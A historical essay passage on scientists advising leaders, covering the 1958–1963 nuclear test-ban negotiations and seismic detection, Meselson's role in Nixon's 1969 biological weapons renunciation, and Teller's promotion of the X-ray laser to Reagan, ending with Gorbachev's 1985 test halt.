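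In *The President's News Conference* of 26 March 1958, Eisenhower (1958) announced that observers chosen by the United Nations would watch a large low-fallout explosion in the Pacific that summer. The device weighed ten tons before the designers added shielding. By the end of July he had cancelled the demonstration, according to commission minutes in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. Nuclear Secrecy's *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957) shows that his staff had told him a year earlier that Khrushchev thought it stupid to talk about clean weapons.

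### Rabi and the President's Science Advisory Committee

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. I. I. Rabi went to the White House on 29 October to present the findings of the Science Advisory Committee, which was then part of the Office of Defense Mobilization. Eight years earlier, he and Fermi had proposed a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb, and he now had another reason for stopping nuclear tests.

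According to the Office of the Historian, Rabi's committee believed that a nearby 100-kiloton explosion (equal to 100,000 tons of TNT) could set off the warhead for the new Soviet long-range missile early and with little force. Rabi wanted to build a missile defence that would exploit this weakness. He said the Soviets seemed certain to discover what they lacked if they went on testing, so the government should consider stopping tests at once.

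Eisenhower recalled that he had often said America should agree to stop testing while it was ahead, but he worried about how to explain a sudden reversal to the public and the allies. Strauss questioned the study's assumptions and said the Soviets could always "steal our secrets". Rabi told the president in front of Strauss that accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence had been a great mistake. Eisenhower asked whether the different groups of scientists respected one another, and Rabi answered only that they had known each other for twenty years or more.

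Before the meeting ended, Rabi said his group wanted the government only to study a halt to testing. Eisenhower asked the rival scientists to meet, agree on a view if they could, and consider whether anyone could test without being detected. His request was sensible, but it assumed that the scientists disagreed mainly about facts.

In November Eisenhower made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his special assistant for science and moved the committee into the White House, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Office of Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. The committee became the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Nixon abolished in 1973. Its members could now advise Eisenhower without going through Strauss.

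Teller soon felt shut out. In a 1958 memorandum published by Nuclear Secrecy, Strauss recorded Teller's fear that if he wrote to the president, White House staff would refer the letter to Killian, and the president might never hear of it or get only "a brief and disparaging version". Strauss thought Teller was probably right. Szilard had similar grounds for complaint about Groves in 1945.

Eisenhower got on well with his new advisers. At a meeting with Killian and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, he said that scientists should work toward no longer having to devote their talents to weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*.

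### The study of 1958

In January 1958 the National Security Council requested a study of a halt to nuclear testing. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, chaired a group from the Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department, the CIA and the science committee. The group asked whether America could monitor a halt and what each side would lose by it. According to a record of the committee's work held by ICAAD, the group reported on 28 March without making recommendations.

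The *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* (Office of the Historian) found that a practical system could detect and identify nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union and China, except for some small underground ones. The existing American network could already identify explosions of 10 kilotons or more in the air or on the surface in both countries. This finding mattered a great deal five years later because it meant the United States could check a ban on those tests without entering Soviet territory.

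Bethe used charts to present the report to a room full of generals and cabinet officers. He remembered that Dulles asked searching questions and that most of the others listened "in stony silence". General Herbert Loper, a Pentagon representative on Bethe's panel, strongly dissented.

The science committee then met for three days in Puerto Rico to decide what the findings implied. Its members concluded that a halt would leave the United States with a technical advantage for a few years, "which will otherwise be lost", as quoted in Brotherhood of the Bomb. They gave up on starting the halt before that summer's tests because the commission and the Pentagon would never have approved it. Dulles soon cited their conclusion in a review of disarmament policy, according to the Office of the Historian.

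The members' argument that a halt would preserve an American lead was well suited to persuading a president, but would have been unlikely to persuade Khrushchev. He had his own reasons for a halt. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests, and on 31 March it announced that it would stop testing. Khrushchev sent a letter calling on America and Britain to do the same (Office of the Historian).

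### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Eisenhower replied by proposing that experts first study how to check compliance with an agreement. He told Khrushchev that if they worked out the practical details in advance, a political agreement could begin to operate very shortly after ratification (Eisenhower). Khrushchev resisted at first but accepted in May. Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July until late August 1958 at what became known as the Conference of Experts.

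Distant observers can detect explosions in the air by their radioactive debris and pressure waves. An underground explosion may release no debris, so they have to rely on seismometers, which also record earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at each station first moves away from the source. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, so the ground first moves away from the source at some stations and towards it at others. If several stations clearly record a first movement towards the source, the event was an earthquake.

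When an event is small, the ground's constant background vibration hides the first movement, so the analyst knows that something happened but not what. In the *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, officials rated the existing American system 90 to 100 per cent certain to detect a 10-kiloton underground explosion, but unable to identify it as nuclear.

The experts in Geneva therefore recommended a much denser network of 170 to 180 control posts around the world, as Papers Past's *Geneva Report* shows. They thought it could identify most events down to about five kilotons. But each year 20 to 100 continental earthquakes would still look like five-kiloton explosions, according to the passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. Inspectors would have to visit the site of each suspicious event and search 40 to 80 square miles, because the instruments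 could not locate it more precisely.

The experts agreed unanimously that "a workable and effective control system" was feasible. According to Physics Today, they based their estimates for underground explosions on a single test, the 1.7-kiloton American shot Rainier. They also left governments to decide who would staff the control posts and who could order an inspection, which were the most sensitive questions for a secretive state.

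Lawrence, one of the American delegates, surprised Bethe by being willing to accept a ban. He fell ill in Geneva and died that August.

In direct response to the report, Eisenhower announced on 22 August that America would suspend tests from 31 October, and he invited the Soviet Union to negotiate. He had previously insisted that any test ban be part of a larger disarmament package, according to TIME's *Who called the Geneva test-ban conference?* Talks between America, Britain and the Soviet Union opened on the day the suspension began.

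### New data and the "large hole"

In October 1958, just before the suspension, the United States set off several more underground explosions, including a five-kiloton shot called Logan. The seismic signals were weaker than the experts had predicted from the Rainier test. American scientists calculated that the Geneva network would perform only as well at about 20 kilotons as the experts had said it would at five. When American diplomats presented these results in January 1959, the Soviet delegation refused to reopen the experts' report, which both sides had signed.

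Killian's committee set up a panel of 14 experts under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner to look for ways to improve the network. According to ICAAD, on 6 March 1959 the panel also had to issue a special report on how a country might conceal an underground explosion.

The method of concealment was called decoupling. A buried bomb is normally packed tightly in rock, which it crushes, sending out strong seismic waves. If the same bomb explodes in the middle of a large cavity, its pressure spreads over a much larger area of wall. If the pressure is low enough, the wall flexes and springs back without breaking, and only a weak wave escapes. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation and a consultant to Livermore, worked out the theory with colleagues. Early calculations suggested that a cavity in salt might weaken the signal by a factor of about 300, so a large explosion could look like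 a tiny one.

A joint group of American and British scientists accepted that the "large hole" might hide explosions from the Geneva network and that governments would have to re-examine it (Office of the Historian, *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*). Killian told the new Secretary of State, Christian Herter, that experience with the Geneva talks had convinced the committee of the need for better technical preparation and deeper understanding (*Letter From Killian to Herter*).

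The practical objection to decoupling was that the cavity would be expensive and slow to dig. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein's history of the negotiations, gives an estimate of $3.2 million and almost a year for a cavity big enough for a 100-ton explosion. The volume has to grow in proportion to the explosion, so hiding five kilotons would take a cavity fifty times larger, and the diggers would have to get rid of the salt without anyone noticing. A government determined to cheat might still have paid for it. American scientists had tried the idea with chemical explosives, but by September 1965 they had not tested it with a nuclear explosion, so throughout the negotiations nobody knew how well it worked.

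The presidents' offers followed these findings quite closely. In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, where detection was certain, but Khrushchev turned him down. In February 1960 Eisenhower offered to ban underground tests as well, but only those above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which his scientists put at roughly 20 kilotons. Moscow accepted on condition that both sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests. In May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the Paris summit collapsed. By July Douglas Dillon, the under secretary of state, feared the Soviets would end the talks by claiming the Americans were not serious (the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*).

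Meanwhile the United States had begun Project Vela, a research programme on detection that received more than $51 million from Congress in its first two years. The programme transformed seismology. A prototype station in Oklahoma could locate events as small as about one kiloton from over 2,000 miles away, but could begin to identify them only when they approached five kilotons. The suspension of tests left researchers without new explosions to study until September 1961, when the Soviet Union and then the United States resumed testing.

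In December 1961 the Americans fired Project Gnome, a five-kiloton shot packed tightly in salt. They had predicted a weaker signal than Logan's but got one several times stronger, and stations as far away as Japan detected it. Because the bomb was not in a large cavity, the test could not show whether decoupling worked, but many people took the result as proof that it did not.

Gnome also produced bad news for a test ban. Seismic waves had travelled through the crust at uneven speeds, and the American scientists' calculations put the explosion so far from its real site that inspectors would have had no right to search the real one. The scientists estimated its depth at 80 miles, when it was actually 1,200 feet. If they had not known it was a bomb, they would have called it an earthquake. Few people heard about these errors, so Gnome appeared more favourable to a test ban in the public debate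 than it was.

### Pugwash and the sealed stations

Scientists from both sides were also meeting outside the official talks. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the Franck Report, and the British-based physicist Joseph Rotblat had begun planning a conference after Stalin's death made contact with Soviet colleagues possible. In Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat credits the philosopher Bertrand Russell with starting the movement. Russell's 1955 manifesto with Einstein had called on scientists to assemble. Twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in July 1957 at the home of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Their meetings became the best-known example of unofficial dialogue, a method experts have more recently used for AI.

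Two Pugwash conferences took place in England in 1962. *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) describes the first, held in Cambridge that August, as small, informal and concentrated on disarmament. According to British Pugwash (2025), American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting that year developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed containers of seismic instruments that would work without foreign staff. A few boxes on Soviet soil would have recorded weak signals close to their source, and the seals would have shown any tampering.

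The idea addressed the main Soviet objection to foreign observers. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who attended the September conference in London, told an audience that the Russians saw secrecy as compensation for America's larger number of missiles (Bevard (1962), in *Faculty Group Speaks on Consequences of*). They would have given up something of military value by letting inspectors in, even if they were honest about testing.

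Pugwash could be slow to pass on its results in the West. One participant's private notes, preserved in the Meselson Archive as *Notes on COSWA IX and X* (1963), did not go out to a limited readership until May 1963. Results travelled faster on the Soviet side because the scientists who attended had official approval. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered to accept two or three sealed stations. The Americans welcomed them as an addition to inspections, but not as a replacement.

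Scientific advice in London was more optimistic. Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence, had direct access to the prime minister, Harold Macmillan. By the usual account, he thought the small tests a cheat might hide would not matter much militarily, and he encouraged Macmillan to keep pressing for a ban. In March 1962 the State Department warned its delegation that Britain might use a joint technical report to support its own views on monitoring from outside the Soviet Union, although the report showed no significant improvement (the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*). The two governments had agreed on the measurements but disagreed about how much risk to accept.

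### How many inspections?

By late 1962 the dispute had narrowed to how many inspections a year to allow on Soviet territory. The United States had asked for between 12 and 20 and had come down to between eight and ten. The Soviet Union had offered two or three but had since withdrawn the offer.

On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three on-site inspections after all. He believed the Americans had already said this would be enough, citing a conversation in New York at the end of October between Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, and Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. By the usual account, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had said something similar to the Soviet geophysicist Yevgeny Fyodorov.

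Kennedy replied that there appeared to have been "some misunderstanding". Dean had assured him that the only figure he had mentioned was between eight and ten. Kennedy said he had hoped the Soviet Union would match the American reduction by moving up from its old figure of two or three.

Historians usually report that Wiesner said he had suggested a way to bargain. If Khrushchev renewed his old offer, Kennedy could lower his own figure and the two might meet in between. Someone reporting this to Moscow could easily have left out the second half. Khrushchev's account comes largely from what he told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, in spring 1963. He said he had persuaded his reluctant colleagues to accept three inspections by promising that this would secure a treaty, and that the American reply had made him look foolish.

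Both accounts could be honest. Kuznetsov may have misheard Dean, or Dean may have hinted at more flexibility than he later admitted to Kennedy. It is hard to tell without the Soviet notes of both conversations. Khrushchev had good reason to believe what he heard, because a science adviser with an office near the president's looks like an authorised messenger. Wiesner's informal remark carried more weight in Moscow than he could have intended. He had also spoken as if Kennedy could deliver a compromise, although any treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

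A simple calculation shows how much the difference in numbers mattered. Suppose that five of the fifty unexplained tremors in a year are secret tests, and that inspectors pick sites at random and always recognise a test site. Three inspections would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and eight would have a 60 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, or worse if their instruments had misled them about the location, as with Gnome. The American figure therefore offered a real increase in deterrence, though a government that dreaded exposure might have found even a 28 per cent chance too risky.

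In early 1963 the Americans reduced their demand to seven on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev would not accept more than three. He had already taken a political risk by offering that many, and was unlikely to ask his colleagues for more.

### Sakharov and Khrushchev

Soviet scientists who opposed testing had to appeal to Khrushchev himself, and Andrei Sakharov tried several times. His memoirs are the main source for what happened. He had calculated that the fallout from each megaton exploded in the air would eventually kill thousands of people, most of them far away and not yet born. In 1958, when the Soviet Union was about to resume testing after a short halt, he persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, to fly to Yalta and urge Khrushchev not to resume. Khrushchev rejected the advice, and Kurchatov's standing with him suffered.

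In July 1961 Khrushchev told a gathering of atomic scientists that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note saying that this would help only the Americans and would endanger the negotiations. At the banquet afterwards, Khrushchev replied at length in front of everyone that Sakharov was a good scientist but should leave politics to those who understood it. In September 1962 Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev to try to stop a test he considered a pointless duplicate of another. Khrushchev promised to have someone look into it, but the test went ahead.

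Sakharov easily reached Khrushchev and made himself understood. But he had no standing committee supporting him, and Khrushchev could treat one physicist's objection as a matter of personal conscience.

Sakharov made his last attempt in 1962, after a colleague, Viktor Adamsky, reminded him of Eisenhower's old offer to ban tests everywhere except underground. Sakharov took the idea to Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, who promised to pass it on. He later heard that people at the top had shown great interest, and he was proud of having contributed to the treaty. He may well have contributed, but the idea did not depend on him, since America and Britain had formally proposed such a treaty in August 1962.

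### The treaty of August 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for an agreement. Khrushchev raised the test ban in his letters to Kennedy as the crisis ended, and Kuznetsov was in New York to settle the removal of the missiles when he spoke to Dean. But the crisis did not resolve the technical dispute. In November the scientists on Meselson's panel still called inspection the principal obstacle to a ban, and the quarrel over the number of inspections came later.

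In March 1963 Macmillan wrote to Kennedy urging a new attempt at a test ban, and they proposed sending senior negotiators to Moscow. In June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech and announced that America would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. On 2 July Khrushchev offered a ban that left out underground tests. He was by then openly quarrelling with China, and an agreement with the West had become more useful to him. The negotiators, with Zuckerman in the British party, finished in less than two weeks, and the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

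The treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It does not provide for inspectors, control posts or sealed stations, because each country monitors the others with its own instruments. British Pugwash claims that the 1962 meeting influenced the treaty. The meeting certainly influenced the bargaining and may have helped to build trust, but the black boxes were meant to detect underground tests, which the treaty allows.

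Scientists' most solid contribution was to show in which environments a test ban would need inspection. Bethe's group made this distinction in 1958, and the 1963 treaty follows it almost exactly. The science committee also gave Eisenhower a reason to consider a test ban on its own merits, while Strauss and the weapons laboratories were telling him it would be dangerous. Scientists and campaigners who warned about fallout made it easier for politicians to support a treaty that moved the explosions underground.

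Their work on detection also gave opponents of a ban new arguments. Every study of underground tests revealed some new way to cheat, and opponents could always demand a certainty that no instrument could provide. The worldwide network proposed in 1958 would have performed far better than governments then thought a complete ban required, but nobody had built it. Richards and Zavales describe a general belief in 1963 that seismic methods were inadequate for monitoring underground explosions. Even so, better seismology alone would probably not have produced a complete ban that year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go on testing, Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept a handful of inspections, and Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of three by the time the negotiators reached Moscow.

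## 1969–1987: Scientists close to the governments of Nixon, Reagan and Gorbachev

In the summer of 1963, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was a consultant at the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency assigned him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead, he recalled at the age of 94 in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. At Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, a colonel showed him a building about seven storeys high, with fake windows, where the Army made anthrax spores. When Meselson asked why the Army made them, the colonel said that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs.

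Meselson thought the best reason to give up biological weapons was that they were cheap. The United States benefited from the fact that very few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal. If it developed a weapon that could kill on a similar scale for far less money, it would show much weaker countries how to threaten it. He later compared this to making hydrogen bombs for a dollar apiece. Unlike Bohr, who had asked Roosevelt to bargain with a temporary lead, Meselson argued that the United States could protect its lead by giving something up. His argument did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union.

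He still had to get it to the president. The agency's director suggested the subject to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, who replied that his staff were too busy. Meselson kept writing papers, but he credits his eventual access mainly to his friendship with Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. They ate in the same lunch room and belonged to the same arms control seminar, and Meselson drove Kissinger around at a Pugwash meeting in Europe. After Richard Nixon won the 1968 election and chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, the two men met by chance at Boston airport, and Kissinger asked, "What should I do about your thing?" Meselson offered to write him some papers.

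### The review of biological weapons

Kissinger also had an official reason to take up the subject. On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked him for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Meselson briefed senators in closed session the same day. In the published version of his argument, *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, Meselson said that American policy could have an important and possibly decisive effect on whether other countries held back. Kissinger ordered the review on 28 May in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969).

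Meselson also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's new novel about a lethal organism from space. He says Kissinger passed it to Nixon and told him it had made a big impression. Kissinger's letter of thanks, in the Meselson Archive, is dated 23 June, nearly four weeks after he ordered the review, so the novel probably did not prompt the review.

In August, Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, also wrote to Kissinger about a day-long meeting of 29 scientists, lawyers and disarmament experts, most of whom Kissinger knew. The President's Science Advisory Committee had finished its own study that summer. Lee DuBridge, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and was now Nixon's science adviser, sent Kissinger the committee's recommendations on 22 October. The committee recommended renouncing all offensive biological warfare, ending purchases of material for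 it and destroying the stocks. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, summarises the memorandum.

The military argument for this advice was that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for germs. A soldier who breathes in anthrax or tularemia keeps fighting until he falls ill days later. Wind and sunlight make the effect hard to predict, and an infectious agent may spread to the attacker's own side. America also didn't need germs to deter a germ attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered Nixon reasoning that America would never use germ weapons and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

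The political scientist Jonathan Tucker, reviewing a history of the American programme in *Biological Warfare*, points out that secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a large scale. He thinks Nixon's renunciation was partly an attempt to persuade poorer countries that the weapons were not worth having, and calls this message misleading. Meselson's argument about their cheapness also depended on their being effective. A weapon that adds little to a nuclear arsenal may still be very attractive to a government without one, but only the first, less alarming point was suitable for a public announcement.

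Opposition inside the government was weak. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of retaliating with biological weapons, but Laird favoured research for defence only. On 17 November, State Department officials advised their Secretary to support Laird. Officials at a 30 October meeting of Kissinger's review group had asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The final decision relied on that distinction.

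Kissinger recorded Nixon's decision in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* on 25 November. The United States would renounce all biological weapons and limit its programme to defensive research. The memorandum still allowed any offensive work the defences required, which later gave other countries a reason for suspicion. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax.

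It is hard to say how much of this was due to Meselson. Wampler describes him as a key critic but says that thinking inside the administration was moving in the same direction, and Laird's request for a review was prompted more by heavy criticism of American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Nixon plainly enjoyed the credit, and the next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs.

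### The paper on toxins

Meselson's influence is easier to see in a smaller decision that followed. Toxins are poisons produced by living things, but chemists may also be able to make them, and Nixon's announcement had not settled whether they counted as biological weapons. The Army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a toxin meant to make people ill without killing them. The Joint Chiefs thought only the second was worth developing, but they wanted to keep the option.

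In January 1970 Meselson wrote Kissinger a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?" As Meselson remembers it, Kissinger gave Nixon three choices and recommended the middle one, which would have banned toxins from living organisms but allowed the same substances if chemists made them. Nixon was at his holiday home in Key Biscayne, Florida, and that evening Kissinger's party could not find the paper. Kissinger telephoned Meselson, who was out at dinner, and then their friend Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, who could not find his copy either. Kissinger later called Doty again to say that the paper had turned up and that Nixon had decided to prohibit all toxins.

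The paper dealt at length with the weight of artillery shells and the absorption of toxins through the skin, but Kissinger later told Meselson that only one section had mattered to Nixon. That section, "The Authority and Credibility of the President", quoted a *Washington Post* writer who asked how the president could "renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism". The line was inaccurate, since Nixon had given up only the first use of chemical weapons. Meselson normally kept politics out of his technical papers, but he included the line because the words were not his. This account rests on Meselson's recollection, half a century later, of Kissinger's remark. It is believable because Nixon had just won praise for the earlier decision and stood to lose some of it.

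### The convention and the secret Soviet programme

Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in August 1969, and Nixon's decision committed the United States to support the treaty's aims. The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but accepted a separate biological treaty in 1971. In April 1972 governments began to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The United States had already disarmed for its own reasons, so it did not have to give up anything more and had little reason to bargain over inspection as hard as it had in the talks on nuclear tests.

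The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and drugs. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but no comparable instrument can detect what is growing in a fermenter, and the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in the 1980s the biologist Matthew Meselson found this plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible, and Meselson led the research that traced the victims to a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

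American conduct gave Soviet officials an excuse for their own biological weapons programme. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks that such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. The revelations may have helped to keep the programme going, but they cannot explain why Biopreparat was started, because that happened two years earlier.

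Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but in July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the result, partly to protect companies' secrets. Meselson thinks the drug industry's association never asked its members about inspections. After the Americans had left the talks, Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, told him over lunch that Merck would have welcomed inspectors at its factories because its valuable secrets were in its research laboratories. Vagelos was only one executive, but his account contradicted what the association had told the government.

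### The end of the science committee

Nixon had taken the Science Advisory Committee's advice on biological weapons but did not value the committee. Some of its members and consultants had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner, and the physicist Richard Garwin had testified to Congress against the airliner. The members saw no conflict in this, because they thought they had a duty to advise the president in confidence and to give the public their own opinion. Nixon saw them as staff working for his opponents. After his re-election, he abolished both the committee and the post of science adviser in early 1973.

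Congress restored the post of science adviser in 1976 but not the committee. Ronald Reagan's first adviser, the physicist George Keyworth, set up a new science council, but it reported to him rather than to the president. Keyworth got the job partly because Edward Teller recommended him. Teller had complained during Eisenhower's presidency that the science adviser stood between him and the president.

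### Teller and Reagan's speech of March 1983

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. Its supporters reasoned that if one country built a defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it, so neither would be safer. Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, disliked the treaty. He wanted the government to spend more on the X-ray laser, a new weapon at Livermore, and in September 1982 he made the case to Reagan at the White House.

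This type of X-ray laser is a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin metal rods, each pointing at a target. In the instant before the explosion destroys the rods, its radiation strips electrons from the metal's atoms. As electrons fall back into place, the atoms emit X-rays, which travel along the rod and stimulate other atoms to emit more. A narrow beam leaves the end of each rod, so in theory one bomb in space could destroy many missiles at once.

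On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. By the usual account, Keyworth learned of the plan four days before the speech. His council had been studying new military technology but had not recommended such a defence. He overcame his doubts and helped with the text, but nobody had asked him about feasibility when Reagan could still easily have dropped the idea.

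The journalist Robert Scheer holds Teller mostly responsible. In a reply to a critic, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *The Whistle Blower*, he wrote that all the available evidence indicated that Reagan's hope rested on the X-ray laser as Teller had promoted it in 1982. Reagan needed some reason to think a breakthrough was possible, and few people were offering him one.

But Reagan had wanted a defence against missiles for years. As governor of California, he heard Teller talk about missile defence at Livermore in 1967. In 1979 he visited the command centre in Colorado that watches for an attack and was troubled to learn that it could track a Soviet missile but do nothing to stop it. He hated the idea that a president's only choices would be to retaliate or surrender. On 11 February 1983 the Joint Chiefs told him that defence deserved more attention, and their encouragement came much closer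 in time to the speech than Teller's visit did. Admiral James Watkins, who made the case, had talked to Teller in January, so Teller may also have influenced Reagan through him.

The speech did not mention the X-ray laser, and Reagan disliked the idea of a shield made of nuclear bombs. On the whole, his convictions explain why he gave the speech better than Teller's influence does. Teller's influence is clearer in what the government later believed about the technology.

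### Woodruff's unsent letters

Roy Woodruff directed the weapons programme at Livermore, including the X-ray laser. He supported the research but disagreed with what Teller and Teller's protégé Lowell Wood were telling Washington about it. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, later asked him which statements he considered "overly optimistic and technically incorrect". He pointed to a letter from Teller to Keyworth of 22 December 1983 and to two letters sent a year later, one to Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator, and the other to Robert McFarlane, by then the national security adviser.

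In the letter to Keyworth, Teller wrote that the laser was entering its engineering phase, but Woodruff thought physicists had not yet established whether it could ever be a weapon. A year later Teller told Nitze that a device the size of an executive desk might one day shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force. Nitze had to judge what a missile defence was worth in arms control negotiations, and a negotiator who believed Teller would be reluctant to trade it away.

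The physicists had produced laser light in underground tests, but they were far from having a weapon. A weapon's beam would have to stay narrow over thousands of kilometres. Simple geometry shows that the beam from a laser rod a millimetre thick and a metre long will be a kilometre or more wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometres, with its energy spread very thinly. There was also doubt about how bright the beam was. The Energy Department, which owned the laboratory, told the GAO that the measurements had no "design flaw", but conceded that the intense pulse interacted strongly with the measuring device and that scientists had questioned whether the quoted power was correct.

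Woodruff drafted letters to correct Teller, but Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, asked him not to send them. Teller held no management post but could write to the White House as a famous scientist and a friend of the president, while Woodruff, who was responsible for the programme, had to ask permission. Like the Chicago petition of 1945, which Groves had held back, Woodruff's corrections failed at the first step, because they had to go through a laboratory that benefited from the claims they disputed. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), promising reports on the laser had helped Livermore win more federal money.

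Woodruff resigned as associate director in 1985. He said the laboratory then demoted him to entry-level status, and in 1987 the University of California, which ran the laboratory, promised to reinstate him in a suitable job (Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*). The dispute became public that October, when a group of scientists opposed to Star Wars released one of his letters. Energy Secretary John Herrington told weapons scientists not to air their disagreements in public.

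GAO's auditors supported Woodruff only in part. In *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), they confirmed that he had written the letters and held them back at Batzel's request. But they also found that laboratory managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he now called misleading. Representative Pete Stark called the report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked the GAO to retract it, but the GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). If the auditors were right, others at Livermore shared Teller's optimism, and officials who asked them might have heard much the same.

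Keyworth knew that Teller's access could be a problem. In June 1985, in *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President* (Keyworth, 1985), he warned the White House chief of staff that Teller would see Reagan that afternoon and would probably talk about the "bomb-pumped laser". The meeting was supposed to be with Reagan alone, but Keyworth wrote that he assumed the chief of staff or McFarlane would also be there. Keyworth himself was not much more cautious, as he thought two other Livermore lasers could be used to demonstrate by 1988 or 1989 that missile defence was feasible.

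The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, published the most thorough outside review in April 1987. Its panel, which included weapons scientists and had access to secret data, concluded that even in the best circumstances it would take at least ten years of intensive research to know whether lasers and particle beams could defend against missiles. The leading candidates needed to become at least a hundred times more powerful or more precise, and in some cases much more. For the X-ray laser, researchers still had to confirm much of the basic physics. The review strengthened the sceptics in Congress, but it came four years after Reagan's speech, when contractors, laboratories and allies already had an interest in the programme.

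Teller kept his access to the White House after the GAO published its report on 30 June 1988. *New Director Shifts Balance Of Power At Livermore Lab* (Heppenheimer, 1989) describes how he and Wood returned in July to show Reagan and Vice President George Bush a different weapon, called Brilliant Pebbles. It consisted of many small interceptors in orbit and did not use the X-ray laser.

### Velikhov and the halt to Soviet tests

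In 1983, soon after Reagan's speech, a group of Soviet scientists formed to study it and to talk to Americans. Its leaders included Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Sergei Kapitsa, whose father, Peter Kapitza, had invited Bohr to the Soviet Union during the war. The American physicist Frank von Hippel began meeting with them on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project had founded. According to von Hippel (2013), the Americans did not know in 1983 and 1984 that Velikhov belonged to the "brain trust" of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985.

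Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan's officials replied that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and did not need more for a while, and suggested they might be cheating with small explosions at their test site in Kazakhstan. The officials had less reason to suspect cheating at the other Soviet test site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, because instruments in Norway monitored it, as von Hippel notes in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021).

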